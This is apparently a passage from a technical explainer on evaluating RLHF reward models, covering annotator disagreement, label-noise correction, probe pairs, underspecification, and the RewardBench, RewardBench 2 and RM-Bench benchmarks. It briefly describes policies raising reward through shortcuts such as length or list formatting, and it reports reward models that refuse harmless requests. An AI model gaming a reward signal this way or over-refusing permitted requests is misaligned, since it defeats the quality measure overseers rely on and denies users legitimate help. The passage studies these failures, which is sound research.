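On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and the new mean-and-variance model have practically the same accuracy, 0.663 and 0.664. But the mean-and-variance model's output is somewhat useful for identifying pairs that annotators disagree about, while the gap between the Bradley-Terry rewards is not.

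If about 11% of the 500 test pairs are contested, as in MultiPref as a whole, AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The Bradley-Terry model's 0.458 is therefore consistent with chance. Nemotron's 0.400 is harder to attribute to chance, and it reflects a tendency for contested pairs to have larger gaps than uncontested ones.

Training on majority labels treats a narrow win and a unanimous one alike, which explains part of the failure. But training on all votes did not help, probably because a small gap can mean several things. The gap should be small if annotators agree that two responses are equally good, but also if half of them love the first response and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average probability from the Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes was 58%, compared with 67% on agreed preferences.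 Since the gap shrinks for ties, flagging small gaps will pick out pairs that nobody feels strongly about.

Contested pairs can also have large gaps. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers and a sizable minority strongly dislikes them. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward detail, so the more two responses differ in detail, the larger the gap between their scores. The minority may object most to the model's ranking of the pairs with the largest gaps.

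The mean-and-variance model has a second output that can represent this disagreement. For each response it predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much annotators differ about that response. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ allows for annotators who judge two similar responses alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. They then divided the curve into ranges, one for each label annotators could give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs, with negative values, apply to preferences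 for B. Training adjusts μ and σ until the predicted shares of these labels are close to the real ones.

For example, two pairs could each have a mean difference of 0.4 and no correlation, but both standard deviations are 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second.

| Predicted share of annotators | σ = 0.3 for both | σ = 1.5 for both |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 30% |
| A slightly better | 40% | 18% |
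| Tie | 58% | 18% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 19% |

A single reward per response would give the same gap of 0.4 in both cases. To detect the second kind of pair, the team computed

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treated low values as contested, with λ tuned on 500 other pairs.

The older training loss in the table shows how much the finer labels matter. It uses only which response won, ignoring ties and the strength of each preference. This loss depends only on the mean difference divided by the combined standard deviation, so when annotators split evenly, it is the same whether the model treats the two responses as equally good or as divisive. A model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 0.533.

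An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak for practical use. Suppose the detection scores of contested and clear pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer removes the 55 most suspicious of the 500 MultiPref pairs from training. About 11 of the 55 would be contested, compared with 6 if the developer picked pairs at random. The other 44 would be clear pairs removed unnecessarily.

The best detector on HelpSteer2 predicts the distribution of annotators' 1–5 scores for a response, then multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. Zhang and colleagues also used it on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts. They read the 50 prompts it scored highest and found that 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16% were underspecified. People could plausibly disagree about how to respond to such prompts, but the researchers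 did not categorize a random sample of other prompts for comparison.

Judges that write a verdict can declare a tie, which scalar reward models cannot do. In the same study, a language-model judge rarely declared one where it would have helped. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.8% of pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when annotators diverged (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%), as it should.

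### Separating stable opinions from slips

Some votes are mistakes rather than opinions, so a reward model that disagrees with a vote is not necessarily wrong. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to correct for these mistakes when scoring classifiers of online content. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. The method estimates how often votes differ from primary labels, then scores the classifier against the primary labels.

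The estimate comes from annotators who judged the same item twice. Suppose a vote on a yes-or-no question differs from the annotator's primary label with probability f. The two answers contradict each other if exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

$$d = 2f(1-f), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2d}}{2}$$

If a share v of the votes on an item is "yes", the estimated share of annotators whose primary label is "yes" is

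$$v^* = \frac{v - f}{1 - 2f}$$

with negative values set to zero. In data from Jigsaw, a Google unit that collected ratings of toxic comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that about 60% of them had called toxic. This gives f of about 0.18, and a 60–40 vote becomes roughly 65–35. On an item with a 90–10 vote and the same f, the whole minority would disappear as noise.

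Gordon and colleagues applied this to five tasks. For each task, they scored an "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer, so it would get a perfect score on pooled labels.

| Task | Oracle's accuracy on raw votes | Oracle's accuracy on primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
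| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Gordon and colleagues scored the fifth task, toxicity, by AUROC, here the chance that a comment labelled toxic scores higher than one labelled non-toxic. The oracle's AUROC was 0.734. A real classifier's fell from 0.973 on pooled labels to 0.726 on primary labels. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUROC than the oracle, which only answers yes or no, so the oracle's result isn't quite the upper limit that Gordon and colleagues take it to be. This doesn't affect the large drop for the real classifier.

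The corrections depend on an accurate estimate of f. For datasets without repeated judgments, the team predicted each annotator's votes from patterns in other people's votes, as a film recommender does, and used the prediction error as f. On the adult-content data, where they could try both methods, repeated judgments gave an f of 0.054 and prediction gave 0.226. They also tested the full method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times. It moved the estimated accuracy only 27% of the way from the raw-vote figure to the figure based on each annotator's most frequent answer.

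None of the five tasks used preference pairs. To apply the method to a reward model, a developer would need individual votes and would have to show some annotators the same pair again once they have had time to forget it. Swapping the order of the two responses would be sensible, because some people favour whichever comes first. If annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, 400 repeated judgments at each level of agreement would estimate f with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The developer would then count how often the reward model's preference matches annotators' estimated primary choices.

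Labels with more than two options need a different noise model, because the method assumes that an annotator who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the other labels. An annotator who thinks A is slightly better is surely more likely to choose a tie by mistake than "B is significantly better".

Repeated judgments by the same annotator could change how we interpret agreement figures for preference data. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the same held for preference pairs, f would be about 0.15, and two annotators with identical stable opinions would agree only 75% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed 72% of the time in the training data. Most of their disagreement could then be inconsistency,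 although the 25% rate may not carry over to a different task.

The correction also leaves stable mistakes in place, because an annotator who makes the same mistake every time has a perfectly consistent primary label.

### Accuracy for each annotator

An average over all votes can hide a model's low agreement with some annotators. If a reward model agrees with 80% of annotators on 75% of pairs and with the other 20% on only 45%, its overall agreement is still 69%. Reporting accuracy for each annotator would reveal the difference, but only with enough votes from each. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 189 MultiPref annotators cast about 2,000 votes on the 500 held-out pairs, or roughly 11 each. At 66% accuracy, the standard error for one annotator is about 15 points, so the individual figures would vary widely even if the model agreed equally often with everyone. Pooling annotators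 into groups, or holding out more of each person's votes, would make the estimates more precise.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, measured prediction error for individual annotators. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of English text ratings, on topics such as hate speech and politeness. Most of the algorithms try to predict each person's ratings, but predictions were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared width of the rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

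The number of ratings an annotator had contributed made no detectable difference to how accurate the predictions were for that person. The team had expected worse predictions for people with fewer ratings, but the estimated effect was 0.001, and its confidence interval included zero.

These algorithms may neglect minority opinions, but the pattern could also come from annotators who click at random. Those annotators also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their answers. The study's disagreement score doesn't separate them from people with steady but unpopular views. Repeated judgments would help here too, because careless annotators contradict their own earlier answers more often than principled dissenters do. The study used neither preference pairs nor reward models, so it is a reason to check reward models for this pattern, but it doesn't show how strong the pattern would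 be.

### Training on clear and contested pairs

Contested pairs may also affect what a reward model learns. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

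The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The low-agreement result is unsurprising, because in one of the paper's examples each summary received 11 votes, so any label naming a winner is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that in high-agreement pairs, the better summary is so obvious that the model can learn to pick it from superficial features.

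They also compared each model's rewards with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The figures are for each model's most accurate version.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
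| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

When they used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the spread-of-agreement model again gave the best results and the low-agreement model the worst. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE scores are weak evidence of quality, because in Stiennon and colleagues' tables ROUGE matched individual annotators' choices only about 58% of the time.

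The model that was most accurate on held-out comparisons gave rewards that correlated best with expert ratings of coherence and relevance. But their correlation with factual consistency was 0.35, less than half that of the model trained on high-agreement pairs. A developer who needed summaries that stay true to their source would therefore have picked the wrong model by relying on held-out agreement.

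## Probe cases whose better text is known in advance

A reward model can score well on held-out pairs without measuring quality, even if every label is correct. Developers usually draw the held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so a feature that predicts the labels in one set also predicts them in the other. Such a feature is a shortcut if it isn't what makes a text better, and length is a common example.

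Suppose annotators compare 1,000 held-out pairs of summaries, each with one accurate and one inaccurate summary. They always prefer the accurate one, which is also longer in 950 pairs. A reward model that only measures length agrees with the annotators on 95% of pairs, and so does a model that judges accuracy but makes random mistakes on 5% of pairs. On the 50 pairs where the accurate summary is shorter, the first model gets every pair wrong and the second gets about 95% right. A policy trained on the first model's rewards can raise its score by writing longer summaries that are no more accurate.

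### Equal agreement, different rewards

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the general problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this for reward models. They trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch on general text. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. The team then trained each copy five times on the same preference pairs, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

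The 25 models had almost the same held-out agreement. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on chat responses, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. This doesn't show that either model was wrong, because several of the 16 responses may have been about equally good.

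The scores that the models gave to each other's choices are better evidence. A reward model will usually score its own choice higher than other models do, because best-of-N tends to select responses that the model overrates. Models that shared its pretraining seed also scored the choice higher than other models did. Some of the overrating therefore came from the pretraining seed, which held-out agreement hadn't revealed. The models' rankings diverged further when the team trained policies on the rewards, especially if the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was small.

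Averaging several reward models helps with errors they don't share. On Reddit posts at the largest model size, summaries chosen by the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model. However, the judge was another reward model trained on the same data, so it may have had some of the same faults.

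Averaging reward models did not remove the shortcuts they shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful, about half of the responses became lists under three of the five reward models, and also under the average of all five. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. A developer who compared the reward models with each other, or checked whether the labels favored lists, could easily have missed the shortcut.

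A more direct check is to make pairs of texts in which the suspected shortcut favors the worse one. Two proposals from 2020 brought this approach into language-processing research. CheckList tests one capability at a time, a practice borrowed from software engineering. Contrast sets are test items that experts have changed slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes too.

### Probes from the summarization project

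Stiennon and colleagues built several probes for their two reward models. Each row in this table compares a better text with a worse one, and the last two columns show how often each model scored the better text higher.

| Better text | Worse text | What the probe isolates | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | Who did what | 93.1% | 97.4% |
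| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | Sentence order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | The same sentences, shuffled | Order in a less coherent text | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | Relevance | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post from the same forum | Relevance beyond the general topic | 98.8% | 97.2% |
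| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | Length without new information | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written summary | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | A stock phrase that doesn't belong | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The last probe uses only posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model preferred the summary with the irrelevant question about two-thirds of the time. It may have learned that a request for advice is a sign of a good summary, since many posts on other forums end with one. A model that ignored the question would have scored about 50%, so the smaller model's score of 34.3% indicates a preference for the wrong text.

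The larger model agreed with annotators more often on held-out pairs and did much better on the irrelevant question, but it was much worse at penalizing the repeated title. Neither difference on the probes could be inferred from held-out agreement. These differences may not be due to model size, because retraining with a different seed could have produced different results.

Three other probes compare human-written summaries with sentences copied from the post. The 6.7B model scored the human summary above the first two sentences 73.8% of the time, but above the first three only 56.4% of the time. The third sentence adds length and information, so the drop may come from a bias towards longer text or from a real improvement in the copied text. These probes are weaker because the difference between the texts doesn't establish which is better.

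In the project's most realistic probe, annotators made small changes to improve existing summaries. Other annotators then chose the better version without knowing which one had been edited.

| Effect of the edit on length | Human judges prefer the edit | 1.3B model prefers the edit | 6.7B model prefers the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
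| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

Over all edits, the 6.7B model is within two points of the human judges. But judging from the averages, only about 24% of the edits shortened the summary. A rule that always picked the longer text would have chosen the edited version about 76% of the time, so a score of 83.7% is only about eight points better than that rule.

The human judges also preferred shortening edits less often than lengthening ones, by 12 points, compared with 23 points for the 6.7B model. If the human figures reflect how much the edits improved the summaries, about half of the model's gap comes from a bias towards length. Without the human comparison, one might have attributed the whole gap to that bias.

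Some edits may also have failed to improve the summary. If so, the model and the human judges should tend to reject the same edits. For edits that lengthened the summary, they agreed 80.2% of the time, as expected from independent choices (0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114 ≈ 0.80). For edits that shortened it, they agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with the 58% expected from independent choices. Some of the shortening edits therefore probably made the summary worse, and the model may have been right to reject them. This comparison is approximate because the agreement figures exclude cases where the human judge was uncertain.

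Changing a word or two can affect the reward. Replacing "a guy" with "my ex" in a summary about pining for someone raised the reward by 0.69. In another summary, about a friend who smashed the phone after seeing a picture of the writer's tarantula, an annotator corrected one word about what the writer had lost, and the reward fell by 0.64.

### Building a probe

A developer starts with a specific suspicion, for example that the reward model ignores false details in summaries. In one post about a first date, the writer plans to cycle to the beach. The developer can take an accurate summary that mentions cycling and change "cycling" to "driving". The false version has the same length, tone and structure, so if the reward model ranks this pair wrongly, it most likely missed the false detail.

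It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Deleting a sentence removes information but also shortens the text, and adding a false claim lengthens it. When a second difference is unavoidable, the developer can build pairs in both directions, as the summarization project did with some edits that lengthened the text and others that shortened it. A model that always prefers longer text will then do well on one set and badly on the other.

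People who don't know which text was edited should then judge the pairs. They may find that an edit spoiled the grammar or that an intended flaw doesn't matter. If they prefer the supposedly better text only 76% of the time, the developer shouldn't expect the reward model to prefer it every time. Discarding every disputed pair makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so the developer should report how many were discarded.

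A control checks whether the model passed for the intended reason. In the example, the developer could replace "cycling" with "biking", which is just as accurate, so the model should prefer the original about half the time. If it prefers the original to both "driving" and "biking" 90% of the time, it may be penalizing something the edits share, such as less natural phrasing.

The simplest control is to score the same text more than once. Interconnects scored five identical copies in one batch and got rewards ranging from −1.98 to −2.74, because the software handled batches incorrectly for that type of model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap would correspond to a 68% preference for one copy over another.

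The result also needs a measure of sampling error. If the model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 75% on 100 pairs has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 300 pairs. These figures hold only if each pair provides separate evidence. If a developer makes 100 pairs by changing the names in one story, the model will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

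Two models tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only the first model is right on b pairs and only the second is right on c pairs, the difference in their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two models rank the same 100 pairs, and only the first is right on 12 of them (b = 12) while only the second is right on 4 (c = 4). The first model then leads by 8 points, with a standard error of 3.9. If the models had instead scored 75% and 67% on two separate sets of 100 pairs, the standard error would have been 6.4, and the lead could easily have been due to chance.

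Each probe should have its own score, because an average can hide large differences between models. The smaller reward model averaged 74.1% over the summarization project's ten constructed comparisons, and the larger one averaged 76.7%. But the larger model scored 26 points lower on the repeated title and 40 points higher on the irrelevant question.

### RewardBench

Public benchmarks apply the same idea to many kinds of prompts. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

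How the better response is known differs by category. In most of the 358 Chat pairs, the better response comes from a much stronger language model than the worse one, and in the rest, the two responses had very different quality ratings. The 456 Chat Hard pairs are mainly trick pairs, and in many of them the worse response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt. The Reasoning category (1,431 pairs) covers code and maths. Its code pairs match correct code with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). Its maths pairs match human reference answers with wrong answers from a language model, so a reward model can also pick the better answer by its format.

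Safety (740 pairs) tests for opposite failures. On some prompts, the better response refuses a dangerous or offensive request, and on 250 others it answers a harmless request that contains alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that the team also used to score responses, preferred the refusal on 93.0% of the dangerous requests but the answer on only 41.6% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal on only 18.0% of the dangerous requests but the answer on 94.8% of the harmless ones, so testing either type of prompt alone would have made one of these models look excellent.

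Lambert and colleagues also scored the models on test sets from older preference datasets, a fifth category they call Prior Sets. Three reward models did almost equally well on Prior Sets but differed widely on Chat Hard.

| Reward model | Prior Sets | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 75.3% | 58.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 74.3% | 76.8% |

These models differed in starting point and training data, so they demonstrate underspecification less cleanly than the experiment with random seeds. But someone choosing among them by agreement with old preference labels would have had no reason to avoid the model that did worst on the trick pairs.

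Another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, ranked 91.0% of ordinary instruction-following pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of 134 pairs in which the worse response answered a similar but different prompt. The standard error is 4 points, so the second figure is far below the 50% expected by chance. Some feature of the off-topic responses, perhaps their polish, evidently affected the model's scores more than whether they answered the question.

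The Prior Sets results are harder to compare across models because some models, including UltraRM-13b, had trained on the training portions of these datasets, while others, including the Starling models, had not. Lambert and colleagues gave the category half weight in the overall score, partly because its labels are noisy. ArmoRM led the 2024 results with an overall score of 89.0.

### RewardBench 2

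RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Outside one domain, called Ties, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Random guessing gives 25%, and good models also score lower than they would if they judged one pair at a time. A model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would score 73% if its three comparisons were independent (0.9³). In practice the comparisons are related, because all three involve the same right response, but scores on the two benchmarks still aren't directly comparable.

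| Domain | Prompts | How the right answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge which response is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a stated constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Several models' most common answer, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | A written rubric, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
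| Ties | 102 | The team wrote lists of right and wrong answers |

About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to choose a reward model and those other tests to evaluate the resulting policy, without reusing questions.

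The team also had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model slightly favored responses from the language model it was built on, or from close relatives of that model. If the right responses in the benchmark had mostly come from one family of models, reward models from that family would have had an unfair advantage, so the team used responses from 20 models.

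When a prompt gave precise instructions, they took all four responses to it from the same model. Otherwise, the response that obeyed the constraint might have been a poor answer from a weak model, making it unclear whether it should rank first. They also dropped the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the responses much worse.

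Each item in the Safety domain compares one response that declines the request, fully or partly, with three that comply. A reward model that always favored refusals could therefore score very well, and the domain has no harmless requests that would reveal this bias. The original RewardBench avoided this weakness.

The Factuality domain includes errors that language models made naturally and errors that the team asked them to make. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. A high score on planted errors, such as the 97.4% for reversed roles in summaries, may therefore overstate how well a reward model will catch the mistakes that a policy makes during training. Natural responses are more realistic, but they also differ in style, which RM-Bench was built to control.

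### Questions with several good answers

Most probes ask whether a reward model can tell a better text from a worse one. The Ties domain also checks whether it avoids strong preferences between answers that are equally good. Let C be the rewards for the right answers to the rainbow question, for example, and W the rewards for the wrong ones. The score combines two conditions, that every right answer scores above every wrong one and that the gap between them exceeds the spread among the right ones:

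$$\min C > \max W$$

$$\min C - \max W > \max C - \min C$$

Suppose two reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, but only Model 1 meets the second condition. Reinforcement learning with Model 2's rewards would push a policy from "violet" towards "red" much harder than from "brown" towards "violet". The policy could end up saying "red" every time, even though the other colors are just as good.

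### Scores and their reliability

The table shows some of the highest scores that Malik and colleagues report. The Skywork models are scalar reward models, and the other three are language models used as judges. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

| Model | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
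| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27B) | 40.3 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 75.8 |

Precise instructions were the hardest domain for all five models. The domain has only 160 prompts, so scores between 40% and 66% have standard errors of almost 4 points. The average gives each domain equal weight, so the three smallest domains make up half of it despite having less than a quarter of the prompts. The top model's average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so its 2-point lead over the second model is not strong evidence that it is better.

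Training data affected which probes a model passed. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two different preference datasets. The best model from each dataset had a similar average, 69.4 and 70.5, but the first scored 75.4 on Factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while the second scored 62.5 and 92.3. The choice between them would depend on whether Factuality or Focus matters more for the intended use.

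The labels are also somewhat uncertain. For Factuality, GPT-4o judged the responses, then Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had therefore chosen the labelled answer on every remaining item, yet it scored only 73.3% when the team tested it as a judge. The prompt was different, and if it rated each response separately, ties would have lowered its score. Even so, a label that depends this much on how the model is asked is less reliable than one from a program that checks for a letter.

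Developers can also tune their models to a public benchmark. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, and the team suggests that some of those developers may have optimized for the first benchmark. Those models also differ from each other in more ways, which could weaken the correlation even if nobody tuned to the benchmark. A developer can reduce the risk of such tuning by writing new probe pairs and keeping them private.

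## Contrastive pairs that separate content from style

Many tests of reward models take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. These pairs are easy to make because nobody has to plan an error or check for one. But the two models' responses also differ in length, layout and tone, so a reward model can often pick the better response from style alone. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to earlier benchmarks, including RewardBench.

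Reward models' scores on both benchmarks support the objection. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model, ranked 99.2% of RewardBench's Chat pairs correctly. Most of those pairs match a strong model's response against a weak model's. It ranked only 61.7% correctly on RM-Bench's Chat pairs, where one model writes both responses and the worse one contains a factual error. Chen and colleagues list both scores for 16 models, and the correlation between the two scores is about −0.45. The negative sign could be chance with so few models, but the correlation should be clearly positive if both tests measured the ability to recognize a better answer.

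### Swapping responses between similar prompts

An earlier test, Contrast Instructions, removes the style clue by using only good responses (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*). Each item has two prompts that look alike but need different answers, and a good response to each. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other asks about additive models (red, green and blue). Swapping the responses pairs each one with the wrong prompt but leaves its text unchanged.

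Call the prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their responses $y_A$ and $y_B$. Response consistency is the share of items on which the reward model, given one prompt, scores the matching response higher:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)\,\big]$$

Instruction consistency keeps the response and changes the prompt:

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)\,\big]$$

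Shen and colleagues built items from four public datasets. They used a text-similarity model to compare prompts and kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9. They set the upper limit to exclude prompts with the same meaning. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta.

| | Questions | Translation | Paraphrase | News summaries | Average |
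|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, held-out agreement | 67.3% | 78.0% | 85.0% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Reward model, response consistency | 50.1% | 56.4% | 60.1% | 47.7% | 53.6% |
| Reward model, instruction consistency | 48.2% | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| People, response consistency | 81.0% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.8% |
| People, instruction consistency | 82.1% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |

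The reward models matched three-quarters of the held-out labels but were barely better than chance at choosing the response that fit the prompt. This is probably because both responses in an ordinary preference pair answer the same prompt. If both are on topic, fit doesn't decide the label, so the model learns little about fit from training. A model that ignored the prompt could still do well on held-out pairs, but it would score about 50% on response consistency.

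Other reward models have done much better on similar tests, including Stiennon and colleagues' probes with post titles and RewardBench 2's Focus domain. So the near-chance scores from 2023 reflect one way of training a 7-billion-parameter model and are a poor guide to current reward models.

### Comparisons that training leaves undefined

The low instruction consistency has a simpler explanation. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every reward:

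$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The added number $c$ cancels in the loss, so training cannot correct it. But instruction consistency compares rewards for two different prompts, where $c$ does not cancel.

For example, a reward model might give these scores:

| | Subtractive answer | Additive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive prompt | 2.0 | 0.5 |
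| Additive prompt | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The subtractive answer scores 2.0 with its own prompt and 0.3 with the other, so the model passes. If every reward for the additive prompt were 3 points higher, the second row would read 3.3 and 4.8. The model would still rank the responses to each prompt the same way and have the same loss, but it would fail because 3.3 is greater than 2.0. If such offsets are large and unrelated to which prompt comes first, even a model that ranks every pair of responses perfectly will score near 50%. The measured 49.4% is therefore little evidence of a fault.

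Such offsets are also usually harmless. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both choose among responses to the same prompt, so raising every reward for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which response is best. Offsets do matter if a developer filters training data by keeping every text above a fixed reward, since that compares scores across prompts.

A better version of the test would combine both prompts and both responses:

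$$r(x_A, y_A) + r(x_B, y_B) > r(x_A, y_B) + r(x_B, y_A)$$

Each prompt and each response appears once on each side of the comparison, so any prompt offset cancels, as does a general preference for the longer response. In the example, the change raises both sides by 3, from 3.8 against 0.8 to 6.8 against 3.8, so the model still passes by the same margin.

Response consistency doesn't have the offset problem, so the 53.6% is more informative. The human figure beside it is rough and comes from the majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 randomly chosen items. Its sampling error is about 4 percentage points, far less than the 29-point gap between people and the reward models. But the three authors knew how the test worked, so they could look for the response that belonged to the prompt, while the reward models were trained only to predict preferences.

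The human scores are also lower than some of the items would suggest. In the paper's example from the news summaries, one article is about a woman left homeless by a storm and the other is about a couple who had nearly given up hope of having children. Anyone who read both articles should match the summaries easily, yet humans scored 78% on this dataset. Either the example is unusually easy or some items had faults that made the right match unclear.

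### The effect on a trained chatbot

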